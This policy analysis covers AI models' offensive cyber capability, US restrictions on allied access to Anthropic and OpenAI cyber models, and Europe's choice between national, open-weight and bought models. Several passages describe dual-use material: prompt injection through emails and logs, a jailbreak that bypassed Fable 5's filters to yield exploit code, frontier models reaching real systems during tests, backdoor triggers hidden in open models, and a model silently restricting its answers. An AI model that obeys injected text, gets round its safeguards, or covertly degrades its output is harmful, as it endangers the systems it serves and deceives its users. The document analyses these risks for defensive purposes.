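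The FBI's December advice addresses one way to hijack such a tool. An attacker can hide instructions in an email, an invoice or a support ticket, and the tool may follow them when it reads the text. The FBI wants organisations to build any system that reads untrusted outside material so that it can't start payments, modify records or change settings without a person's approval. If the agency in this scenario connected its older model to its logs, it would be adding such a system, because an intruder can write text into a log. A model that only reads logs and raises alarms could still be misled, but it could not delete a patient's file. The approval step takes time, and a person who has been deceived or is handling hundreds of requests a day may still approve a harmful one.

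### A patient state with a frontier model

In June 2026 the heads of the Five Eyes cyber agencies warned that AI would fundamentally transform attack and defence, and that "the timeline is not years, it is months". The NCSC dates the rise from September, which fits that timetable. But the autumn attackers mostly did familiar things faster, so their attacks are weak evidence about the more serious case of a state that has a frontier model, knows of flaws nobody else has found, and has no need to hurry.

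Several frontier models, including models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, accidentally reached real systems during security tests in the summer. Martin reports that in most cases they got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials. This suggests that even a strong model takes an easy way in when there is one, but it doesn't show what the model would do if the easy ways were closed.

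Results from Zero Energy, the British AI Security Institute's hardest range, come closer to answering that. The range simulates a company that holds sensitive research and follows many defensive best practices. The institute built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the design. OpenAI's two newest models still solved it. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) gives the times and costs.

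| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed and tested hypotheses and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen models do in its ranges before. Costs this low would not deter even a small criminal group.

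No security team was watching the range, so the result doesn't show whether the models could have stayed hidden. The network was smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users. A configuration error also gave the models more initial access to the internal network than the testers had intended, though no login credentials. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) lists these limits and quotes the NCSC's warning against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation.

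That warning comes from the NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). The NCSC still thinks it possible, perhaps likely, that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, especially those that don't meet its basic standards. It expects such attacks to be detectable. A median of 15 hours would give an alert team a fair chance to intervene.

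GPT-5.6 Sol, a frontier model in July, failed on the same range even with its safeguards off and nobody defending the network. Good configuration alone therefore stopped a model stronger than the ones most attackers seem to have used this autumn. Sol might have succeeded with a larger budget, and an attacker can keep trying.

Having few exposed systems also protects the agency less against a patient attacker. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state has a 5 percent chance each month of finding a new, usable flaw in something the agency has on the internet. Over two years, its chance of finding at least one is 71 percent. If the agency halves its exposure and the monthly chance falls to 2.5 percent, the two-year chance is still 46 percent. Any small monthly risk adds up in this way. The agency therefore has to assume that such an attacker will eventually get in, and it has to rely more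 on least access, separation, backups and people who notice intrusions.

The NCSC expects open models to reach a level of cyber ability comparable to that of the Astra models during 2027, because open models have trailed the frontier by four to six months. Criminals with a copy of ARTEX or its successor could then attempt what only a few organisations can do today. The NCSC advises replacing or taking offline any internet-connected system that nobody can scan, patch or monitor, and assuming until then that an intruder may already be inside it. It adds that a risk analysis from 2025 or earlier is probably out of date.

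## Allied access to restricted models, from exclusion to cut-off to NATO's use

Until open models catch up with today's best closed ones, a country without a frontier laboratory can use a model that capable only if a foreign company agrees to provide access. In 2026 the companies that offered the strongest cyber models, Anthropic and OpenAI, were both American, and the US government increasingly influenced which customers they could serve.

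### The list of April 2026

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, it limited access to members of Project Glasswing. The core members were eleven large organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation, and about forty others that run critical infrastructure also joined. The Next Web's *Anthropic's Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree* reports that Anthropic added $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations for open-source security. The US National Security Agency (NSA) also had access. The UK's AI Security Institute was among the first bodies outside the United States to test the model, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*.

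The project was meant to let maintainers of widely used software fix flaws before attackers had a model that could find them. Anthropic was open about excluding others, saying it was "not confident that everybody should have access right now".

OpenAI gave access to far more users. In April it offered GPT-5.4-Cyber, which was weaker than Mythos Preview at finding flaws, to thousands of defenders through a trusted-access programme. In such a programme, a company checks who its users are and then relaxes its safety filters for them. Axios' *OpenAI briefs feds and Five Eyes on new cyber product* (2026) reported that the company was also briefing the Five Eyes allies.

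The EU was not part of Glasswing. By 11 May the European Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic without getting access to Mythos Preview, according to Schaefer (2026), in *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*. OpenAI had meanwhile offered its newer GPT-5.5-Cyber to the Commission's AI Office and to European businesses and governments. Large American banks already had Mythos Preview, but European banks, which also run a lot of old software, did not. Harry Law, a researcher at Cambridge, told Schaefer that Anthropic may have wanted to use only the best outside testers and minimize the risk of a leak. The British institute had a record of such testing, which the AI Office did not yet have.

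Anthropic also faced pressure at home to keep the list short. In late April an unnamed official told the Wall Street Journal that the White House opposed a plan to expand it from about 50 organisations to 120. The White House objected because of the risk of misuse and because Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve so many users without making the service worse for federal agencies, including the NSA.

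The risk of misuse does grow as members are added to the list. Suppose each member has an independent 1 percent chance per year of letting an outsider into its account. The chance of at least one leak in a year is 39 percent with 50 members and 70 percent with 120. A small group from a private online forum did get into Mythos on the day of the announcement. But Anthropic can close a leaked account once it notices, which it could not do with a stolen copy of the model. The calculation leaves out the benefit of adding a member, who may repair software that nobody else on the list would examine.

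Even so, the list grew to about 200 firms with access by early June, according to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026). At the end of May, Anthropic also offered access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. According to heise's *Anthropic opens Mythos*, the two sides still had to settle the terms, including how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems when European bodies used the model.

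### The suspension of June 2026

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to Glasswing members. They are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards. When its filters block a cybersecurity question, it passes the question to the older Claude Opus 4.8.

Three days later, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own employees. The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time and gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that the White House gave the company 90 minutes to comply.

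The order was aimed at foreigners, but Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. The shutdown also affected the NSA, which was using the latest Mythos model, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026). Anthropic's older public models stayed available, and some organisations kept Mythos Preview, which the order did not mention.

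The government acted after learning of a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic replied that this was routine defensive work. In its own tests, weaker models such as Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and every model it tried could write the same exploit code.

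That reply addresses the reported bypass but not the broader concern. Anthropic suspects that no company can yet make safeguards perfect, and it expects someone to eventually find a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities. A government might reasonably want to act before that happens. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), the administration also maintained that Amazon had raised its concerns and that Anthropic had not responded seriously.

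On 14 June about 100 security professionals published an open letter asking Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, to lift the order. Within two days more than 125 people had signed it, including the cryptographer Bruce Schneier and Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook. They wrote that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders" with no real risk to justify it. They also described models of this class as "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, as SC Media reported.

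Those two claims are hard to reconcile, because if other models are nearly as good as Fable 5, attackers gain little from it but defenders also lose little without it. The signatories were most convincing about the bypass itself, which unlocked only code review that many models can do. They were less convincing about exploiting flaws, where the best open-weight model still clearly trailed Mythos 5 two months later.

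Access returned in stages.

| Date | Model | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Nobody |
| 26 June | Mythos 5 | More than 100 American companies and federal agencies |
| 1 July | Fable 5 | Users worldwide |
| By 10 September | Mythos 5, but not the newer 5.1 | ENISA |

In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for organisations on an approved list and for their foreign employees, but reserved the right to change the list "at any time". On 30 June the government lifted the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time. Foreign members of Glasswing still had to wait for Mythos 5, because Anthropic was coordinating any wider access with the government.

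ENISA had lost its promised place during the suspension. It met Anthropic in June and learned the next day that it would no longer get access, according to National Technology News' *Anthropic leaves select firms with Mythos access*. It got access in September, for defensive use only. Anthropic also reportedly withheld Mythos 5.1 from the UK's AI Security Institute, the first time it had left the institute out of testing before a release, according to Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

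### Washington's reasons and the allies' complaint

The American government had reasons that an allied government might share. A model that finds software flaws for a hospital will also find them for a thief who has stolen the hospital's password. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself* lists the Fable 5 bypass and the discovery that unauthorised people had used restricted models as two reported causes of the June order. Lutnick's letter also refers to "diversion risks", the danger that an exported technology ends up with someone who should not have it. The White House wanted American organisations to fix their software before rivals had similar models, and a leak to a rival would have ended that lead early.

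Anthropic agrees that governments should be able to block unsafe models. It objected to how this order came about and asked for a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts.

The allies complained about dependence more than about any one decision. European banks and hospitals run much of the same software as American ones and face the same attackers, but they could not find out what the new model would uncover in their systems. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, objected that ENISA had spent weeks petitioning a private American laboratory for a look at a threat to EU infrastructure. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, reportedly warned other G7 leaders that the ban showed the danger of relying on American models. The ban came without warning, so even governments that accepted all the American reasons for it could not have prepared.

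The two positions conflict less than they seemed to in June. The American reasons support vetting users, watching for leaks and sometimes delaying a release. They are much weaker reasons for a rule based on nationality, which treated a British government tester the same as a hostile hacker and ended up cutting off the NSA. The allies can't expect a company to hand over its most dangerous model on request, and Anthropic and the EU needed months to agree on what ENISA could do with it. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls the American approach volatile, which seems fair because the government imposed the controls, loosened them for a list of American organisations and dropped them, all in less than three weeks.

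The allies' complaint is also fairly new. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a GovAI study, examined 375 model releases by four American companies between 2018 and May 2026. It found that the companies delayed or withheld 11 percent of them in the EU and 7 percent in the UK. The study tentatively attributes 56 of these 68 cases mainly to regulation, above all data protection law. In the first five months of 2026, the companies delayed no public release in either place, but they offered several models only to selected users. American security concerns may now limit Europe's access to frontier AI more than European regulation does.

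### What allies have done with access

OpenAI now gives defenders trusted access through a programme called Daybreak. OpenAI lists partnerships with Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, France, Germany, Poland, the Netherlands and ENISA. Ukraine's digital ministry uses Daybreak to defend civilian infrastructure.

NATO's Communications and Information Agency gives the alliance's core institutions access to OpenAI's cyber models, and NATO has used up to 300 billion tokens in a month, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI*. The British institute allowed a model 100 million tokens for one attempt at its simulated company network, so 300 billion would be enough for 3,000 attempts.

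A token count can't show whether any network became safer, and it can make the work look larger than it was. An agent often has to read everything in its session again each time it takes a step. If it takes 100 steps and each adds 2,000 tokens, it has 200,000 tokens of distinct text, but it reads

2,000 · (1 + 2 + … + 100) = 10.1 million tokens,

or about 50 times as much. OpenAI describes the NATO figure as a raw count of input and output, so it probably includes this kind of repetition. The company also did not specify the period, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI says NATO uses AI tools to help defend allied networks* (2026) points out, and "up to" implies that other months were lower.

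In the first week of November, participants in NATO's Crossed Swords exercise in Tallinn used Daybreak to build, deploy and test AI agents for cyber operations, with people in charge. An exercise like this trains staff and shows where agents go wrong, but it does not involve stopping a real intruder.

The evidence that software was repaired comes from European agencies and involves smaller numbers. *NATO's AI cyber defense work hits up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens* (Zorz, 2026) reports the results below.

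| Agency | What it examined | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ENISA | Software used across EU institutions | Four vulnerabilities, all with published fixes |
| ENISA and CERT-EU | 27 software projects | Maintainers confirmed 95 percent of the 88 issues they assessed |
| CERT Polska | RouterOS, which runs MikroTik's network equipment | Six vulnerabilities, with published fixes |

CERT-EU handles security incidents for EU institutions, and CERT Polska does similar work in Poland. The review of 27 projects by ENISA and CERT-EU produced about 84 confirmed issues, or about three per project. Some may not have mattered for security, like most of the real bugs that Anthropic's scanning service reported to curl. The reviewers used several companies' models, so the findings can't all be attributed to OpenAI's.

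The Polish case comes closest to showing that AI helped stop attacks. CERT Polska's researchers directed the model, checked its findings on real systems and confirmed that MikroTik's fixes stop the attacks they had seen. It is unclear whether those attacks happened on real networks or only in tests. AISLE's tests with small models suggest that an older model might also have found some of these flaws. But the agencies' access led to fixes for software that European organisations use, and American members of Glasswing may never have searched some of that software for flaws.

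### Whether a few months are enough

The Council on Foreign Relations describes the White House's original plan as a "window of opportunity" in which American companies and agencies would use the best models to fix as many flaws as possible before adversaries had similar ones. It cites estimates that China's leading models are three to eight months behind, close to the British institute's estimate of four to seven months for open-weight models.

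GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that nearly matched Mythos Preview's score at writing exploits, appeared on 14 August, 129 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Defenders had those 129 days to find a flaw, get the software's maker to fix it and get users to install the fix. The table uses 52 days for the maker's fix, the average in 2021.

| Flaw found | Fix published | Days left to install it before GLM-5.3 |
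|---|---|---|
| 7 April | 29 May | 77 |
| 7 May | 28 June | 47 |
| 6 June | 28 July | 17 |
| 23 June | 14 August | 0 |

Seventy-seven days is plenty of time to patch a browser that updates itself. But in an ENISA survey, 45 percent of IT service providers took more than three months to patch critical systems (Zorz, 2026, *EU cyber scores look healthy, but 45% of surveyed IT providers take*). They would have missed the 77-day deadline even for a flaw found on the first day. A hospital that takes the 471-day average would have missed it by 13 months.

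Software makers with a strong model can probably write a fix in much less than 52 days, but someone must first decide which reports are real. By early June, Mythos had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to The Next Web. Curl's lead developer estimates that assessing a report takes hours to days and that the fix is usually quick after that (Stenberg, 2026, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*). At four hours each, 10,000 reports would take 40,000 hours, or about 60 people working full time for four months. The software industry can spare 60 people, but only a few people know each program well enough to judge the reports about it.

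The estimate also leaves out findings that turn out to be wrong or unimportant. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot by GitHub and Microsoft that reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six open-source projects.

A head start can temporarily leave users who are slow to install updates worse off, because each published fix shows attackers where a flaw was. A four-month head start therefore works well for software with a capable maker and automatic updates, but badly for equipment that a hospital patches once a year.

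The advantage does not vanish on the day a comparable model appears. Attackers need time to search with it, and they will be searching software that has already lost many of its easier flaws. Each new frontier model also starts another head start. For an ally, the time available is roughly

head start = lag of the attacker's model − delay in the ally's access.

If attackers use open-weight models that are four to seven months behind, an organisation with access to a restricted model from the first day has a head start of four to seven months. ENISA began testing Mythos 5 about three months after its release, which cuts the head start to one to four months. Counting from Mythos Preview, ENISA waited five months, and by then anyone could download GLM-5.3. Access from the first day gives no head start against a state that has its own frontier model.

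The delay did less harm to widely used software, because fixes made by Glasswing members reached Europeans too. It mattered more for programs that only European organisations use or maintain. An agency that had started checking these programs in April, with the best open-weight model it could download, might have found many of the easier flaws during the five months that ENISA spent waiting.

### How access can fail

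A cut-off is the most obvious failure, but the one in June did not leave defenders without AI. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 were still available, and GPT-5.5 solved slightly more puzzles than Mythos Preview in the American government's CTF-Archive tests. An agency whose scaffold worked with both companies' models could have switched quickly. But a second American supplier offers little protection against restrictions imposed by the American government. During the same weeks, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to government-approved partners at the administration's request.

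The harm also depends on when the cut-off comes. Losing a model for two weeks hardly matters in a search for 20-year-old flaws, but it could be disastrous during an intrusion, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face needed only hours to take over several groups of servers.

An ally can also keep formal access to a model but be unable to use it enough. The White House argued that a longer list would slow the service for federal agencies. This put those agencies first, and in a shortage a foreign hospital would probably be among the last to be served. Price also limits use. For a week after Fable 5 returned, subscribers to most paid plans could use up to half of their weekly allowance on it, and after that they had to pay extra.

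The British institute calculated that a run of up to 100 million tokens with an Opus model cost about $85. At that rate, 300 billion tokens a month would cost around $255,000. This is only a rough guide to NATO's bill, because NATO uses different models and may pay less. Dylan Browne, the general manager of NATO's communications agency, has said that usage data will help it "optimise costs" and compare suppliers. A local water company could not afford a bill close to that size. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) promises $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support for essential services in the United States and abroad. However, the Council on Foreign Relations warns that duties to shareholders could make it harder for laboratories to keep funding defenders.

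Safety filters can block defensive work even when the defender has access to the model. Anthropic's filters are smaller AI systems that check each exchange and stop requests that look dangerous. The company deliberately sets them to block some requests that are probably harmless, because a looser setting would let more harmful ones through. It made this safety margin larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The filter it added to end the June dispute in Washington also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, which makes the model somewhat less useful to defenders everywhere. In July, filters stopped Hugging Face from using hosted models to investigate an intrusion into its own systems.

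Trusted access is supposed to solve this problem, but it brings back the risk of misuse that the filters were meant to prevent. In *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It* (2026), Ondrejka, a technology executive whose company sells AI software to military commands, argues for giving verified defenders more freedom. He concedes that an intruder could steal a verified user's credentials. Vetting therefore has to continue after an account is opened, with checks for unusual use.

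A hidden limit is harder to deal with than a refusal. In June Anthropic apologised because Fable 5 had been silently restricting its answers to users suspected of copying the model. If something similar happened during a search for flaws, the agency might take an empty result to mean that its software was safe. It can guard against this by regularly checking that the model still finds known flaws in a test program.

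An agency that uses a hosted model must also send its material abroad. The model's answers can be as sensitive as the questions, because a list of unrepaired flaws in a power grid would save an attacker months of work. Anthropic keeps Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to study attempts to get around the safeguards. This is a sensible way to catch misuse, but during that time it exposes an ally's material to American legal demands and to anyone who breaks into the company's systems.

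An agency can reduce this exposure by choosing what it sends. ENISA and CERT-EU's review covered source code but not live applications, according to Fox and Lion's *NATO uses up to 300 billion OpenAI tokens a month* (2026). Sending open-source code to a foreign company reveals little, because anyone can already read it. Network maps, patient records and logs with working passwords are sensitive, and the agency could reserve those for the older model on its own servers.

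## A national model, a self-hosted open model or bought access: Europe's choice

An agency that keeps its sensitive material at home needs a model it can run there. It can get one from its own country's laboratories or download a foreign one. The European Union set out its policy on this in July 2026, a week after the US government lifted the June controls on Anthropic's models.

### The Commission's plan of July 2026

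The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers all three options. The Commission wants European organisations to join the access programmes for restricted foreign models, start using the open models they can already download, and eventually rely on European AI for sensitive work, including defence.

The plan includes little money. EU research programmes are spending €200 million on AI for cybersecurity and on the security of AI itself, up to the end of the current budget period. Three of the projects, on detecting attacks, responding to them and repairing systems automatically, start at the end of 2026. Another €100 million is for defence technology companies, with an unspecified share going to cyber and AI firms. The Commission estimates that Europe's own frontier models would need "hundreds of billions" of euros, at least a thousand times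 the research money, with most of it coming from private investors.

The Commission and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, are writing a Blueprint on which European organisations should get access to restricted models and on what security conditions. It should also set out what the EU does if a provider or a foreign government withdraws a model. The Blueprint creates no new duties for providers, so an American company can ignore it. Since August the Commission has had the legal power to demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate its risks, but that doesn't entitle a hospital to use the model on its own software.

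The plan sets no date or required level of cyber ability for a European frontier model. The Commission has awarded time on European supercomputers to the EUROPA consortium, which is to build an open-source model in all 24 official EU languages. The Commission is also preparing a research initiative with France and Germany.

Five of the plan's nine key actions, including the Blueprint and a platform for testing AI on defensive work, are due in the last quarter of 2026, so early December is too soon to judge most of the plan. Europe's position has improved in two ways since July, though neither clearly resulted from the plan. ENISA got access to Mythos 5 in September, following an offer Anthropic made in May. In October the French company Mistral published the weights of its largest model, which it trained on its own computers.

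The plan's advice on what to do now may be more useful than its hopes for a European frontier model. The Commission tells operators of critical services to use open models now, and it recognises that installing fixes is harder than finding flaws. It is also starting a pilot in which public bodies and companies sponsor open-source projects by lending them staff or AI tools. This could help software that only Europeans depend on, which Americans searching for flaws have little reason to examine.

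### Three sources compared

The sources overlap, because a national model can also be open-weight. The table covers the case where the agency runs the national model on its own servers. If the agency rents the model from a national company instead, its logs still leave its own servers, but they stay under its own country's law.

| | National model | Foreign open-weight model | Bought access |
|---|---|---|---|
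| Ability | Depends on the country; France's is close to the best open models | Four to seven months behind the closed frontier | The best available, for those a provider accepts |
| Continuity in a crisis | Keeps running, and the state can support a successor | Keeps running, but new versions may stop | A provider or its government can end it overnight |
| Secrecy of code and logs | Material stays in-house | Material stays in-house | Material goes to a foreign company |
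| Refusals | The agency can retrain the model | The agency can retrain the model | Filters apply, unless the provider relaxes them |
| Cost | Hardware and staff, plus training for whoever pays for it | Hardware and staff | A price for each use |

Mistral Large 4 is the best case for a European national model. Nolan (2026), in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*, gives the company's own figures. Large 4 scored 41 percent on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, level with the Chinese GLM-5.3 and behind Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 at 60.9 percent. Mistral published the weights 76 days after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, so on this test it was that far behind the best Chinese open model. That is a small lag for a model trained on a 10-megawatt cluster.

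But Terminal-Bench doesn't measure hacking or defence, and Kimi K3 did much worse at exploits than its coding scores suggested. Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, calls Large 4 the best open-weight model for cyber work. LeMagIT's *Mistral ouvre les poids de Mistral Large 4* (2026) reports that tests by Artificial Analysis support the company's cyber claims but show weaknesses in programming, which defenders need for writing patches. Nobody can state Large 4's cyber lag in months until it has taken a test like the British institute's.

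The cost of using the model is also unclear. Artificial Analysis found that an early version cost more than four times as much per task as open models of similar ability. Mistral says the final version uses 47 percent fewer tokens per task than GLM-5.3. If so, Large 4 is cheaper per task than GLM-5.3 as long as its price per token is less than about 1.9 times as high.

An agency that hosts the model pays mainly for machines. According to Mistral, Large 4 has a trillion parameters but uses only 49 billion of them for each token. This greatly reduces the computation, but the machine must still hold all the parameters in fast memory, which takes about 1,000 gigabytes at one byte each. Suppose, for illustration, that servers, electricity and staff cost $300,000 a year. An Opus run on the British range cost about $85, so the agency would have to make around 3,500 such runs a year, or ten a day,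 before hosting became cheaper. A single hospital would never need that many. A national agency that scans software for all of a country's hospitals might, and the added secrecy could also justify the expense.

### What only a nationally trained model adds

Most of the advantages Mistral advertises apply to any model the agency runs itself. Stock argues that once weights are public "it's impossible to cut off access", which is true of both GLM-5.3 and Large 4. Self-hosting also keeps logs private and lets the agency retrain a model that refuses too much. Because Mistral published the weights, Polish, South Korean and French agencies can all run the same model, and so can attackers.

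Stock gives two reasons to prefer Mistral's model anyway: someone could alter a model's behaviour so that it leaks a company's secrets, and Chinese models may face export controls in future. Mistral competes with the Chinese companies, so it has an interest in raising these risks, but both are worth addressing.

Downloading a model doesn't reveal everything it might do. A developer could train it to act normally until a certain phrase appears. If that phrase turned up in one prompt in 10,000, an agency that tried 30,000 prompts would have a 95 percent chance of hitting it. But no realistic number of tests would find a trigger that was a secret string of characters ordinary text never contains.

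Running the model on a machine with no route to the internet removes part of this risk, because the model can't send secrets anywhere, whatever its developer intended. It could still be designed to miss one kind of flaw, and the agency would trust the clean report. The best protection is probably a second model from a different country, since two rival developers are unlikely to have hidden the same omission. Running several models also helps because they find different flaws. So Large 4 may be more useful to a European agency alongside GLM-5.3 than in place of it.

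A company is less likely to sabotage a national model, because the government can question its developers, inspect its training records and take it to court. Others can still sabotage the model by planting text on the web that the company collects as training data. Only the company's home country gets the full benefit. In Poland, Large 4 is still a foreign model, though it comes from an ally bound by the same EU law.

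The other risk is that developers stop releasing open models. The agency would keep the models it had downloaded, but they would fall a month further behind every month. If its best open model is five months behind the frontier when the releases stop, and a national laboratory stays twelve months behind, the national model becomes the better one after seven months. After a year, the old open model is 17 months behind. If the length of task that frontier models can complete doubles every 4.7 months, frontier models could by then handle tasks about 12 times as long as the old open model can, and about six times as long as the national model can.

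This calculation favours having a national laboratory before the releases stop, because a country that started one afterwards would have no usable model for some time. It assumes that the laboratory can keep up without learning from Chinese releases, which may be optimistic. Retraining could also keep the old open model useful for longer.

A nationally trained model therefore offers better knowledge of how the developer made it and some assurance of a successor. Neither benefit requires the hundreds of billions in the Commission's plan, which would pay for matching the best closed models. To insure against an end to open releases, Europe needs a laboratory that can stay near the level of today's open models, and Mistral appears to be one. But Mistral is a private company that could also stop publishing its weights, so a government that depends on them would want a contract.

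### National models in defensive use

The French armed forces ministry has such a contract, a framework agreement described in TechRepublic's *Mistral AI Wins French Military Deal* (2026). But the agreement is weak evidence about cyber defence, because Mistral (2026) lists multimodal models, robotics, automation and embedded systems as research themes of its work with the ministry's AI agency.

The civilian government made a more specific promise on 18 August, when the minister David Amiel said that the state would use AI to look for vulnerabilities in its administrative systems and would buy it from "sovereign" suppliers such as Mistral, a condition that excludes OpenAI. According to Brandsit's *France is focusing on sovereignty and domestic artificial intelligence*, his announcement followed an attack on the tax administration in which intruders stole data on 678,000 people and organisations.

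A search for software flaws might not have prevented that theft. The security company CybelAngel's *DGFiP Data Breach 2026* finds that the attackers used valid credentials to log in during the first two intrusions, and that nothing flagged the accounts' unusual behaviour. A second login check would have been a better defence. A model reading the access logs might also have flagged an employee's account that was opening thousands of strangers' files, and an older model could probably do that. In this case, the minister's choice of supplier mattered less than the choice of what to use the model for.

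Businesses are at the trial stage. heise online's *European answer to Mythos* reports that Mistral is testing a cybersecurity model with the bank BNP Paribas, whose head of IT, Marc Camus, worries about the number of flaws banks will have to fix at once. Orange Cyberdefense, the security arm of the French telephone company, has early access to a cybersecurity version of Large 4. It plans to add vulnerability-detecting agents to the services it runs for customers, according to Telecompaper's *Orange Cyberdefense to detect security vulnerabilities with Mistral's latest AI model*.

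These announcements give no figures for how many flaws a national model has found or how many of its reports were wrong. The published European results, such as those of ENISA and CERT-EU, come mostly from bought access. This comparison is a little unfair to Mistral, since the weights of Large 4 have been public for only five weeks. Orange could resolve much of the uncertainty about how the three options compare by running Large 4, GLM-5.3 and a hosted frontier model on the same customer's code and publishing the confirmed flaws and false alarms for each.

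Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company's models, or Chinese ones, could find the same vulnerabilities as Anthropic's Mythos, and urged France not to let Mythos scan the army's code (The Decoder, *Mistral CEO Arthur Mensch warns France*). His claim is true of some flaws, since AISLE's small models recognised one of them when shown the right function, but it went too far as a general statement. In May, the French cybersecurity body Campus Cyber (2026) judged that Mythos was probably a real step up, though it wanted an independent European test to confirm this.

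Scanning does not seem to create the almost irreversible dependence that Mensch argued it would, because the repairs remain after the contract ends, and Mozilla could put a new model into its scaffold without rebuilding the rest. Secrecy is a much better reason to keep Mythos away from the army's code. A foreign company would hold a list of the army's unrepaired flaws, and France could never be sure that the company had deleted every copy.

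### What Europe should do, according to four authors

The Commission argues that Europe should build its own AI, warning that without its own computing power, models and data it will remain a "vulnerable user" of systems that others can suddenly switch off. For cyber defence, this overlooks downloaded open models, which nobody else can switch off. If a foreign government cuts off an agency that has downloaded GLM-5.3, the agency loses only the difference in capability between that model and the best closed one. That difference matters for finding the deepest flaws, but much less for reading logs or writing patches. The Commission may still be right that Europe needs frontier AI for its economy, but that is a separate argument with much more money at stake.

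Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) says middle powers can either align with the United States or China, or coordinate with each other. It accepts that alignment has benefits but warns that aligned countries could still lose access to the best models in a crisis. Nine days after the article appeared on 3 June, the American order cut off Britain along with everyone else.

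It instead recommends coordination through a stronger network for sharing threat information, teams that can help across borders, and emergency channels through countries such as Switzerland, Singapore or Britain. It cites as a precedent a 2017 worm that spread to more than 200,000 computers and disrupted English hospitals until a young researcher found a way to stop it. Knowing how to stop such an attack is useful to every country, whatever models it has.

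The weak point of negotiating as a bloc is bargaining power. Chatham House suggests that a bloc could appeal to the AI companies' interest in trust and stability. But pressure on a company achieves little if the company isn't free to decide, and in June it was the American government that stopped access. Anthropic objected to the way it did so. The bloc's members would also still need to download a model, build one or buy access.

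The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* describes full technological sovereignty as unachievable and predicts that Europe will proceed in phases. Home-grown systems would increasingly handle national security data, while businesses would keep using American technology. As signs of this, it cites the French and German domestic intelligence services, which are replacing the American company Palantir with European suppliers. Those decisions show that European governments will pay for independence, but they concern data-analysis software, so they are poor evidence that Europe can match a frontier model.

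This division depends on separating national security from commerce, which often isn't possible in cyber defence. Power companies, banks and private hospitals are businesses, but an attack on any of them can become a national emergency. If they all depend on American AI, losing access would leave a country's most important targets less protected than its ministries. It would make more sense to divide the work by how secret the material is and how much harm an interruption would do. A power company could then use an American model on open-source code and its own model on its control-room logs.

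The German Marshall Fund author also wants a transatlantic forum to settle export disputes before they cause disruption. Allies have something to offer, since the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea control important parts of the chip supply. But a forum would help only if Washington consulted it before acting, and a government that fears an immediate threat may not. The June order gave Anthropic only 90 minutes to comply.

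Ieva Ilves, who advises Ukraine's digital ministry and a Finnish security company, discusses Europe's own mistakes in an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA). Ilves argues that leaving Europe out of Mythos Preview was a rational choice because of EU regulation, a lack of European testing expertise and Washington's declining trust in its allies. The AI Act's duties begin when a company places a model on the European market, so a closed preview may avoid them.

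Regulation is the least convincing of these reasons. OpenAI offered its cyber model to European businesses and governments under the same law, and Anthropic's list also excluded most countries outside the EU. ENISA got access to Mythos 5 in September, a month after the Commission gained the power to fine AI companies. GovAI's study did find that regulation had caused most earlier delays to American models in Europe, so Ilves could be right about AI releases in general but wrong about this one.

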